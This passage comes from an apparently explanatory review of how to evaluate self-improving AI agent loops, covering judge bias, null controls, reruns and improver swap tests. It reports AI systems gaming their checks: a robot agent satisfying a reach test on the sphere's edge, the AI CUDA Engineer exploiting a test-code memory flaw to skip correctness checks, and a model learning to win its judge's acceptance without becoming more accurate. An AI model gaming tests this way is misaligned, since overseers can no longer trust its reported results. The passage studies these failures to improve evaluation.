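| A 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
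| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

Elite with the smaller set was the worst rule, with 20.7% of its promotions false. REUSE made no false promotions, and its final gain was about as large as the best of the others. In an extra experiment with a weaker screen on development data, Sun and colleagues removed the final test and promoted everything that reached that stage. This led to six false promotions in ten runs, compared with none when the test was in place.

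The table also shows that the crudest rule, which promotes whichever candidate gains most, ended with the same final gains as REUSE. Most of its false promotions made the classifier only slightly worse, by 0.89 points at most, and later real improvements made up for them. A company that cares only about the final classifier would have lost nothing by using the crude rule here. The false promotions would have mattered if every change brought its own problems, such as extra complexity or a new security risk, or if the company had reported the number of promotions as evidence of progress.

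The experiment also doesn't show that adaptation caused false promotions, since the Bonferroni rule ignores adaptation and still made none. REUSE gained much more than the Bonferroni rule with 2,000 examples, but only REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted just the promising ones. In a later set of runs, this meant about four tests in 200 rounds. A variant of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, so much of REUSE's larger gain probably comes from the screening.

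REUSE's lower bounds on the total gain are valid but loose. With 2,000 examples, the bounds for individual promotions added up to 0.92 points on average, while the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the first one gave a tighter bound of 3.10.

This is one classification task, and running 10,000 examples of it takes little computing. An agent may need many minutes of computing for a single task, and loops that improve agents often use fewer than 100 tasks. REUSE would have missed most real gains in such a loop. Sun and colleagues leave coding agents to future work.

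### How much harm reuse does in practice

The theory behind REUSE covers the worst case, in which the improver exploits the evaluation set as much as possible. Ordinary reuse has often done less harm. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite earlier research on machine-learning benchmarks, including the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle, that found less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. On Covertype, too, the reused set of 2,000 examples overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points under the crude rule.

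That is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to agents. A Kaggle competitor learns little more than a score from the hidden test data, whereas the improver in an agent loop often reads full transcripts of failed tasks and can write what it learns, including the answers, into the harness.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, designed a loop with this danger in mind. It limits how many edits a proposal can combine and lowers that limit as the run goes on. Before testing, another language model acts as a critic and rejects any proposal that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Repeated runs of the unchanged harness are used to estimate the noise, and a candidate can't replace the current harness if its score is further below the best so far than noise would explain. A harness that uses more computing must also justify the extra computing with a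 higher score.

Xia and colleagues also ran the loop without these restraints. Chen and colleagues report that this version scored 92.8 on the tasks it evolved on, more than any other version. Its average on other benchmarks was 40.3, within a point of the original harness's, so nearly all of its improvement was limited to the tasks it evolved on.

With the restraints, part of the gain transferred to held-out tasks. A coding harness gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark it evolved on, and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that the loop had never used for scoring. A harness for legal work gained 1.1 points on its own 120 tasks and 2.3 on 40 held-out tasks of the same kind. Differences this small could easily be noise, but they show no sign of overfitting.

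### Gains on other benchmarks

The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, shows a larger drop. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent compare attempts by different versions of itself on the same task, or by one version on several tasks, before each edit. They evolved it on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises, then froze it and tested it on two software-repair benchmarks. The comparison method, HGM, bases each edit on a single failure. Both methods had 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

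| Benchmark | Original agent | After HGM | After the Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, tasks used by the loop | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on its own tasks and 10 to 13 points elsewhere. Overfitting does not explain the whole difference. The other benchmarks test a different kind of work, and SWE-bench Pro is much harder, so even a generally useful improvement might add fewer points there. Liu and colleagues also report that the result held on the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, most of which the loop had not used. The agent had therefore learned something about Polyglot exercises in general, but only some of it helped it repair large codebases.

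HGM's result is more worrying because it gained 27 points on the tasks it used and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Its apparent loss on SWE-bench Pro is only a task or two and may not be real, but the Polyglot score alone would have been a poor guide to whether the agent had become a better programmer. Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary if they repeated the experiment.

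Changing the model is a different test from changing the tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a harness that had evolved with one model on SWE-bench Verified with two other models, whose scores rose by 16.7 and 30.0 points. This is good evidence that the harness did not depend on one model's quirks, but it doesn't show whether the harness would help on new tasks, because the test used the same 60 tasks as the loop.

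Transfer can also fade during a run. In Chen and colleagues' ECG-RSI, a loop for reading electrocardiograms, the error rate on the feedback tasks fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. The gains on seven external benchmarks were 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when results on three of them got worse. Anyone watching only the feedback tasks would have had good reason to continue. Researchers can use external scores to decide when to stop, but those benchmarks then become part of the loop, and the final result needs to be checked on others.

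### When the grader shares the judge's errors

Held-out tasks don't help if the audit grader makes the same mistakes as the judge in the loop. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the damage. The judge's bias is the amount by which it systematically overrates a system, leaving out random noise. The number λ is the share of that bias that also affects the audit grader. Then

overstatement of the gain = λ × (judge's bias for the final system − judge's bias for the initial system)

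Suppose the agent's score with the judge rises by 30 points, of which 5 are real and 25 come from growing bias. An audit with the same judge (λ = 1) would measure a gain of 30 points. A grader with unrelated errors (λ = 0) would measure 5, and one that shares 60% of the bias (λ = 0.6) would measure 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 20. The formula assumes that all scores are on a common scale and that the audit's remaining errors average out to zero.

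A judge that overrates every version by 20 points still measures the gain between versions correctly, because the bias is constant. But bias tends to grow in a self-improvement loop, since each promotion selects for whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

A grader can easily seem independent when it isn't. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, a system in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Two external judges graded the results, but one was the model that generated the synthetic tasks. The judges' scores showed gains, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

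### A judge that accepted its own model's mistakes

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the truth. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had to answer grade-school maths problems without its usual step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged the answers without access to the correct ones, and was trained to produce more of the kind of answer it had accepted.

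After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The test problems were held out from training, so this was entirely a failure of the grader. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy did not grow. The wrong answers were neatly written, with faulty arithmetic, and had not become longer or more elaborate.

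Judges not used in training also missed the new mistakes. The rough estimates of λ below, one for each of these judges, come from one of Zhou's three runs. Each is the growth in that judge's overstatement divided by the growth in the original judge's.

| Audit grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original judge, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 1 |
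| A larger model of the same family, Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, from another company | 76% | 92% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from another company | 48% | 57% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem itself without seeing the answer | 1% | 1% | 0 |

A judge from another company is better than the original judge, but it can still share much of the same bias. A panel of judges doesn't remove the bias either, because all its members respond to how plausible an answer looks. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy the whole panel, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

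The first and last rows of the table use the same model, so the grading method can matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems, but it accepted wrong answers when it was shown them. When prompted to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers on a subset of 128 problems. That fell to 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, even though the proposed answer was still visible.

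Having the judge solve the task first helps only if the judge can solve it and the task has a definite answer to compare against. In a related experiment on code, solving first made a small judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. There is no obvious way to apply this method to essays.

The overstatement also depends on how often the model is wrong. The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, since those are the only ones it can wrongly accept. When Zhou let the models reason normally, they were right on 76% to 88% of problems, and the pass rate overstated their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma model in both roles, the pass rate inflated in only three of five runs.

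A researcher who uses a model judge for an audit should therefore compare its verdicts with correct answers or expert opinions on outputs from the end of the run, as Chen and colleagues recommend. A check before the run would have missed most of the problem here, because the judge got worse as the model learned what the judge would accept.

### Judges that change during the run

Some loops improve the judge along with the agent, which can be useful because a fixed judge may be too weak to tell two strong systems apart. But scores from different rounds are then not on the same scale. If a lenient judge replaces a strict one, the development score rises even when the agent stays the same. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' survey, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed external reference for the changes.

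*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) handles this more carefully. It divides the search into periods, and within each period one frozen evaluator grades every agent. Meanwhile, the loop develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of labelled examples. For an evaluator that reviews scientific papers, these are papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on that set. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and regrades old versions as needed, so that it never compares scores from two evaluators.

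To counter leniency, the system also keeps the papers that the old reviewer accepted, and it rewards new reviewers both for rejecting those papers and for agreeing with the known decisions. In this way it found reviewers that were equally strict with papers by people and by AI.

The loop needs enough labelled examples to measure the evaluators accurately. Iacob and colleagues show that if each evaluator's measured score is within η of its true score, the new evaluator can be worse than the old one by at most 2η. With errors of up to 3 points, the new evaluator could therefore be up to 6 points worse. The loop also reuses these examples every time it replaces an evaluator, so the problems with repeated selection apply to evaluators too.

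The strongest result comes from coding, where ordinary software tests graded the final agents. On held-out tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The tests did not depend on the reviewer's preferences, so this is good evidence that the first agent was better at coding.

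The results for writing papers and proofs are weaker evidence, because the panels that graded them included the system's own evolved evaluators. Chen and colleagues point out that without the evolved evaluator on the proof panel, the evolved system scores 4.03 against 4.08 for an older system that people designed, so it matches that system but no longer beats it. The fixed examples had kept the evaluators comparable with each other, but they could not guarantee fair grades for the proofs.

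### Flaws in test code

Executable tests are usually safer than a model's opinion, but they can also be wrong, and a loop that runs thousands of candidates is good at finding their flaws. In the kitchen-robot project, a test for reaching counted a movement as successful if the arm got inside a sphere around the target. According to Chen and colleagues, the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

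The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025, is a more public example. The system used language models and an evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on common machine-learning operations. Outside programmers soon ran some of the published code and found it was slower than the original or did not do the full calculation. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said it had strengthened the tests and would revise its paper.

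More held-out operations would not have exposed the flaw if the same test code had graded them, because the audit would have had the same error. The outside programmers found the flaw quickly because they timed and checked the code with their own tests.

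## Equal budgets, null controls and repeated runs

Suppose the bug-fixing company's audit is sound, and its agent really has gone from fixing 40% of the locked bugs to 52%. This improvement alone doesn't show that the company's loop learned from the failed repairs. The new agent may use a larger budget for each bug, almost any set of edits might have helped as much, or the 20 nights may have gone unusually well by chance.

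### Three budgets

The test-time budget is what a system spends on each task. Suppose the original agent spends $1 on each bug and the new one spends $2, because the loop added a step that revises the first repair. A fair test would then compare the new agent with the original agent given $2 per bug.

The search budget covers all the work the loop does to find the new version. The company's loop tried 20 edits on 50 bugs each, so its budget included 1,000 repair attempts and the improver's own work. A simpler search should get the same budget.

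The total cost also includes data, graders, failed candidates and the hours engineers spent keeping the loop running. Whether the loop was worth running depends on this total. If it comes to $6,000 and the new agent fixes 12 more bugs in every hundred, each extra fix over the next 1,000 bugs costs $50, not counting any increase in the cost of running the agent.

Chen and colleagues warn that matching one of these budgets doesn't match the others. Two loops that each test 20 proposals can differ widely in tokens, computing and hours, so a study should state which budget it held equal. Of the 90 studies in their survey, 87% compared the loop with some baseline, but only 37% gave the baseline the same budget.

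### Best-of-N sampling and random search

The simplest way to spend more at test time is to try again. In best-of-N sampling, the agent makes N separate attempts at a task and a checker picks one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and the checker is perfect, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 20% success rate and five tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. So if a loop raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 60% but the new agent costs five times as much to run, the old agent could have done better by trying five times. By the same formula, the company's original agent, which fixes 40% of bugs at the first attempt, could fix up to 64% with two attempts, compared with the new agent's 52% for the same $2 a bug.

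If an agent repairs a bug in 20% of its tries, five independent tries with a perfect checker would succeed 67% of the time. Real checkers and tasks give a lower rate. If the checker also accepts one wrong repair in ten, and the agent submits the first repair it accepts, the rate falls to 58%. With no checker, picking one of the five repairs at random gives 20%. Attempts at the same bug also tend to fail together. If the agent can't repair half of the bugs and has a 40% chance per try on the rest, its average is still 20%, but five tries with a perfect checker succeed only 46% of the time. A tester therefore has to run the repeated-tries baseline, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

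Random search applies the same idea to the search budget. The company could have the improver make 20 independent edits to the original agent, none building on an earlier success, then test each on the development bugs and keep the best. If the loop can't beat random search on the audit, improving the agent step by step had no benefit.

### Code evolution against simple baselines

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, usually starting from the better ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared such systems with two baselines. Random sampling generates many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for another batch using a random selection of those that ran, whatever their scores.

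| Problems | Equal budget | Evolutionary system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems from programming contests | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

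The ShinkaEvolve paper's first author helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so an unfairly weak setup is an unlikely explanation. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and a second might change some of the nine results.

In the fourth comparison, the search methods designed harnesses for maths competition questions. Every harness they found, including those from random sampling, did worse on the test questions than majority voting, which means asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer. The searches had chosen harnesses using noisy scores. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the best fifth of the randomly sampled harnesses with more repetitions before choosing, they found one about as good as a vote over ten answers.

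A comparison at equal spending can also be unfair if one side gets better hints. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert advice, such as which arrangements to consider and which software to use. It reached its published result in three runs out of three with that prompt, and in one out of three with a plain prompt. In another problem, all the methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, so the human reformulation improved the bound far more than the choice of search method did.

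### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for loops that rewrite an agent's harness. Each method got five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement lets each attempt build on the one before. Harness evolution uses the attempts to revise one harness for all the tasks. The scores are averages over three models.

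| Method | No access to the task's tests | With access: tasks solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | not applicable |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |

With access to the tests, the evolved harness solved 79.0% of tasks, but most of the improvement came from having several attempts. With a single attempt, it solved 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original harness in the same setting.

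This comparison leaves out one advantage of harness evolution. A better harness can keep helping with new tasks without further search, whereas retries must be run again for each task. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, using another 10 to choose a version, and measuring that version on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after. With so few test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points, but there is no sign of a gain large enough to justify the search.

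Harness evolution did score higher on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. On a second set of games, with 12 hours for each run, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

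More of the same attempts did not produce these gains. However, runs with equal numbers of actions may have used different numbers of tokens. Each harness also adapted to a single game, so the result doesn't show that any of them would help elsewhere.

### The same twelve hours for the original code

A loop that changes how a model learns needs a baseline with equal training time. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten research codebases, each with its own training method. An agent has four hours on one powerful processor to rewrite the method, and it can test its ideas on a substitute for the final score that takes less compute. It submits only the source code. Where the method involves training, the new code then trains a model from scratch for up to twelve hours. An evaluator that the agent could never access scores the result.

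The original code gets the same twelve hours, hardware and evaluator. This comparison is stricter than using a published score, which may come from a shorter run or a different test. On the benchmark's scale, the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them ended below 0.1, so the agents often made the code worse.

The rule equalises the training of the final model but not the search. The agent gets four hours of experiments, while the original code gets no such tuning. A fuller baseline would be the original code after a four-hour automatic search over its settings. This could matter because 141 of the 263 submissions that changed anything left the learning procedure alone and adjusted settings such as training length. Chi and colleagues cite a test of an earlier system, autoresearch, in which classical tuning methods beat the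 agent's edits.

### What null controls remove

An equal-budget baseline replaces the loop with a simpler method, while a null control keeps the loop but removes the information that is supposed to make it work.

To shuffle the feedback, the company would attach each night's results to the wrong repairs, so the improver could not use them to identify which repairs had failed. If the agent still gained 12 points on the audit, the improver did not need the feedback. It would probably have written a good harness from its training alone.

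Accepting changes by coin toss, as in a neutral shadow, keeps the feedback but removes the selection. If this works as well as the real acceptance rule, the nightly test on 50 bugs contributes nothing. For a loop that retrains the model, the equivalent control is a useless reward, such as a random number in place of a grade.

The null run also needs an audit, because its development score can rise by luck. If its audit score rises too, the procedure produces a real gain without the information that was supposed to cause it. Chen and colleagues found that only 17 of 90 studies reported a null control, although their check by human readers suggests that the true number is somewhat higher.

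### Gains from random rewards

The best-known null control of this kind comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards those that match the correct answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with useless ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Without the random-reward control, a reader would have credited the whole 29.1 points to learning from right and wrong answers, when about three quarters of the gain appeared without any such information. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse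 with random rewards. Even for Qwen, the gain from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained both from coin-toss rewards and from rewards for matching a common wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse, and a version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained only slightly.

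Much of the apparent gain in reasoning came from the model getting used to the format of the tests. They wrapped each problem in a chat format that the base Qwen model had not learned to use, which lowered its starting score. Its accuracy was much higher without the chat format.

Researchers disagree about the rest. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. Clipping can favour what a model already does often. Qwen often writes its solutions in the style of a computer program, which works well on these problems, so even random rewards could help by making it do this more often.

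Wu and colleagues instead blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in training. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, although the prompt often left out part of the question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems.

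Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on them. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

This is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused the whole effect. Long sums differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its experiments with random rewards used uncontaminated training data, because the datasets do not appear in Qwen's published list of sources. Such a list is weaker evidence than a model's ability to recite the problems. The paper's explanation is that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

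Another proposal is that random rewards do less harm to strong models because most of their answers are good anyway. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by training two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so answer quality can't be the whole explanation, and something about the model's stage of training matters too.

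The cause is still unresolved, but testers don't need to know it to measure how much of a gain depends on correct feedback. They can run the same training with random rewards. Tests on a benchmark newer than the model and on a second model family would also have exposed the problem here.

### Rerunning the loop

Scoring one final system many times shows how good that system is, while rerunning the whole loop from the start shows how good the systems it produces usually are. Papers often use the word "seed" for both kinds of repetition, after the number that starts a random number generator, so readers can easily confuse them.

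Let σ_run be the standard deviation of true quality between final systems from different runs, and σ_score the standard deviation of a single scoring. With R runs, each scored S times, the average has

standard error = √(σ_run² / R + σ_score² / (R × S))

Suppose the standard deviation between runs (σ_run) is 4 points, and the standard deviation between repeated scorings of the same run (σ_score) is 2 points. Scoring one run 100 times leaves a standard error of 4.0 points, because extra scoring reduces only the scoring noise. Scoring four runs once each reduces the standard error to 2.2 points.

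In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring but did only one run, in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to turn a small untuned language model into a useful one. On a held-out suite of tasks that the agents didn't know about, the model's score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, about level with the 47.9 of the version its developer had released.

During the campaign, the agents rescored 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores, an imbalance that fair coin tosses would produce about three times in a thousand. Selecting the best candidates had again favoured lucky scores, but the effect was 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most, which makes almost no difference to a gain of 39 points.

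We can't tell from these rescorings how a second campaign would turn out. The four agents finished with models of similar quality, but they had copied and averaged one another's models throughout, so they don't count as four independent runs.

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) tests a loop meant to improve a system that detects faked medical scans. The model itself never changes, but over 20 rounds the loop adds notes and image-analysis tools based on the detector's mistakes. The best single result from 49 configurations was 87.0% on the main test, compared with 79.5% without any learning. When Chen and Feng reran that configuration with new learning images, it scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs averaged 79.3%, which is no better than the score without learning.

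The 87.0% system scored 85.4% on 2,000 other images, compared with 76.5% for the original detector, so its high score was not just luck. Reruns were needed to show that the loop could not be relied on to produce another good system, because more scoring would only have confirmed that this one was good. A different configuration, which combined three separate analyses of the mistakes in each round, was more consistent, scoring 86.5% and 81.5% in its two runs.

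The reruns also cast doubt on another of Chen and Feng's results. In one run, a bug made the loop accept every proposed change, and the score finished at 69.5%. The same configuration later reached 87.0% with the bug fixed, and Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the acceptance test. The difference is only 9.8 points when measured against the average of the three working runs, and the 69.5% comes from a single run.

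A few runs can be enough when the gain is large. *MedicalRSI* (2026) reports that three training runs of a medical agent averaged 84.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The best baseline scored 62.8%, and every run beat it by at least 18 points. The runs shared the same initial training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if that step were repeated.

The number of runs a study needs depends on what is being estimated. Chen and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are estimating the average gain or the chance of any gain, and point out that two runs can show that a result repeats but can't establish how reliable it is. Even if three runs out of three bring a gain, the true chance of a gain could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Of the 90 studies they examined, 20 audited at least two runs of the whole loop, and 66 reported only one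 run or didn't state the number.

### When reruns cost too much

Developers can reasonably reply that they can't afford this. The Athanor campaign cost about $11,800, so three more would have cost about $35,000, and loops that train larger models cost far more. Srikanth and colleagues compared two versions of an improver with three runs each, found the result inconclusive, and called further runs "prohibitively costly".

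Shorter reruns are one way to save money. Athanor's best development score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. Four reruns of the $2,400 stage would have cost less than one full campaign and shown whether the agents reliably reach about 60, though not whether they would reach the final score.

If even that is too expensive, a sound audit of a single run can still show that the final system is better than the initial one, and that the loop has produced such a gain at least once. If the developers audited intermediate versions, they can also describe how that run progressed. They can't give the loop's average gain or its chance of success, or conclude that it is better than another loop because its one run ended with a higher score. They should also report how many runs they started, because the best of ten runs will usually be better than the next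 one.

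## Testing whether the improver itself got better

Suppose the bug-fixing company now lets its loop rewrite the improver's prompt as well as the agent's harness. With a sound audit, an equal-budget baseline and several reruns, the company can show that the loop reliably produces better agents. It needs a different experiment to test the recursive claim that the loop has become better at producing them.

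### Why a rising score can't settle it

We can't tell from the agent's scores alone whether the improver got better. If the agent gains 3 points in the first ten nights and 9 in the next ten, the improver may have got better, or the early edits may have made further gains easy. If the agent gains 9 points and then 3, the improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while the remaining bugs got harder to fix.

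Chen and colleagues state the problem precisely. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain on an audit when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. An improver gain at system s means that

g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

An ordinary run never measures both sides for the same s, because each improver works only on the system that existed at the time.

In one example, two systems, A and B, both score zero. Any improver adds an average of 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. The earlier improver happens to work on A and the later one on B.

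| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1, observed | 0.1, never observed |
| System B | 0.8, never observed | 0.8, observed |

In each row the improvers are equal, and the 0.7 difference between the two observed gains comes entirely from the systems. Anyone who compares those gains will wrongly conclude that the later improver is better by 0.7.

Two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to improve. Suppose agent A can't repair bugs at all, while agent B repairs most of them but saves every repair in the wrong folder. Both score zero on the audit bugs, but almost any improver could make B much better with one edit. A fair comparison of improvers therefore needs identical starting systems, not just equal starting scores.

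Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. If each state of the agent always comes with the same improver, a thousand reruns will only measure the same pairings more precisely. Chen and colleagues prove that such data fit equally well with an improver that matters a great deal and one that doesn't matter at all. Real loops involve some randomness, so two runs could pair the same agent with different improvers by chance. But a loop that edits its improver only through its own accepted changes comes close to always pairing the same agent with the same improver.

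### The swap test

The most direct solution is to measure the missing cells. The company would run a swap test like this:

1. Save the improver from the first night and the one from night 20.
2. Give each of them an identical copy of the same agent, say the original one, which fixes 40% of the locked bugs.
3. Give both the same budget, and don't let either rewrite itself during the test.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several times with each improver.
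5. Audit the agents they produce and compare the averages.

If the first improver's agents average 46% and the later one's average 50%, the improver gain is 4 points.

The company first has to decide which parts belong to the agent and which to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, proposes that the learner keep its policy and memory, while the update code, the improver's own parameters and its memory of past improvements move with the improver. Under that split, notes that the company's agent reads while fixing bugs would stay with the agent, and a record of which edits had failed would move with the improver. If one file serves both purposes, the company needs to decide explicitly how to handle it before the test, or part of the agent will move with the improver.

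Han and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the test. In a common-data comparison, both improvers get the same experience, such as the same transcripts of failed repairs. In an interactive comparison, each collects its own. A later improver might do better only in the interactive comparison because it has learned to choose more informative bugs to try. This is a real advantage, but it differs from learning more from the same failures.

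Swap tests are also noisy. If final agents from different runs vary with a standard deviation of σ_run, and each improver gets R runs, then

standard error of the improver gain = σ_run × √(2/R)

If σ_run is 4 points and each improver is run five times, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The company's 4-point gain would then have a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points. The company would need about 16 runs with each improver for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

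A result from one starting agent also applies only to that agent. An improver might be very good at repairing crude agents but unable to improve good ones, so a more general claim requires testing both improvers on each of several starting agents.

### Frozen-improver runs

A frozen-improver run measures how much letting the improver change adds to the agent's gains. The company runs the whole loop twice, starting from the same agent and with the same budget. The improver can change in one run but stays as it was on the first night in the other. If the agent ends at 52% with the changing improver and 47% with the frozen one, letting the improver change added 5 percentage points over those 20 nights.

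This is the more useful figure for a company deciding whether to let its improver change. But it isn't an improver gain, because the two improvers work on different agents after the first accepted edit.

The two tests can disagree. If the improver gets better only on night 20, comparison with a frozen-improver run will show no benefit, but a swap test will show that the final improver is better than the original. An improver might also make one excellent edit on night 5 and then rewrite its own prompt into something worse. That run could still finish ahead of the frozen-improver run, even though its final improver would do worse than the original in a swap test.

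### STOP and the Gödel machines

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues published STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which included one of the first swap tests with language models. Its improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of another program. STOP gives the improver its own code to improve, while the language model stays the same. As Chen and colleagues describe the test, the improver from each round worked on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions and with a cap on model calls. The self-improved improver beat the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

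The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied the idea to whole coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, has the parent edit its own code, tests the resulting child on coding tasks and adds the child to the archive.

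Its developers ran two ablations, and the full system beat both. In the first, a frozen-improver run, the original agent made all the edits. In the second, they removed the archive, so each new agent could build only on the latest one. The second ablation measures the value of a broader search, not whether the improver got better.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing agents. This is plausible, since both are programming, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM, 2025), included in the earlier coding comparison, found that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from its descendants' scores. For example, an agent may score well with tangled code that later edits tend to break. HGM therefore guides its search by the performance of an agent's descendants. This is a better way to choose parents, but it can't replace a swap test, because descendants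 inherit their ancestor's code and may do well due to either a good starting point or a good improver.

### MetaRSI

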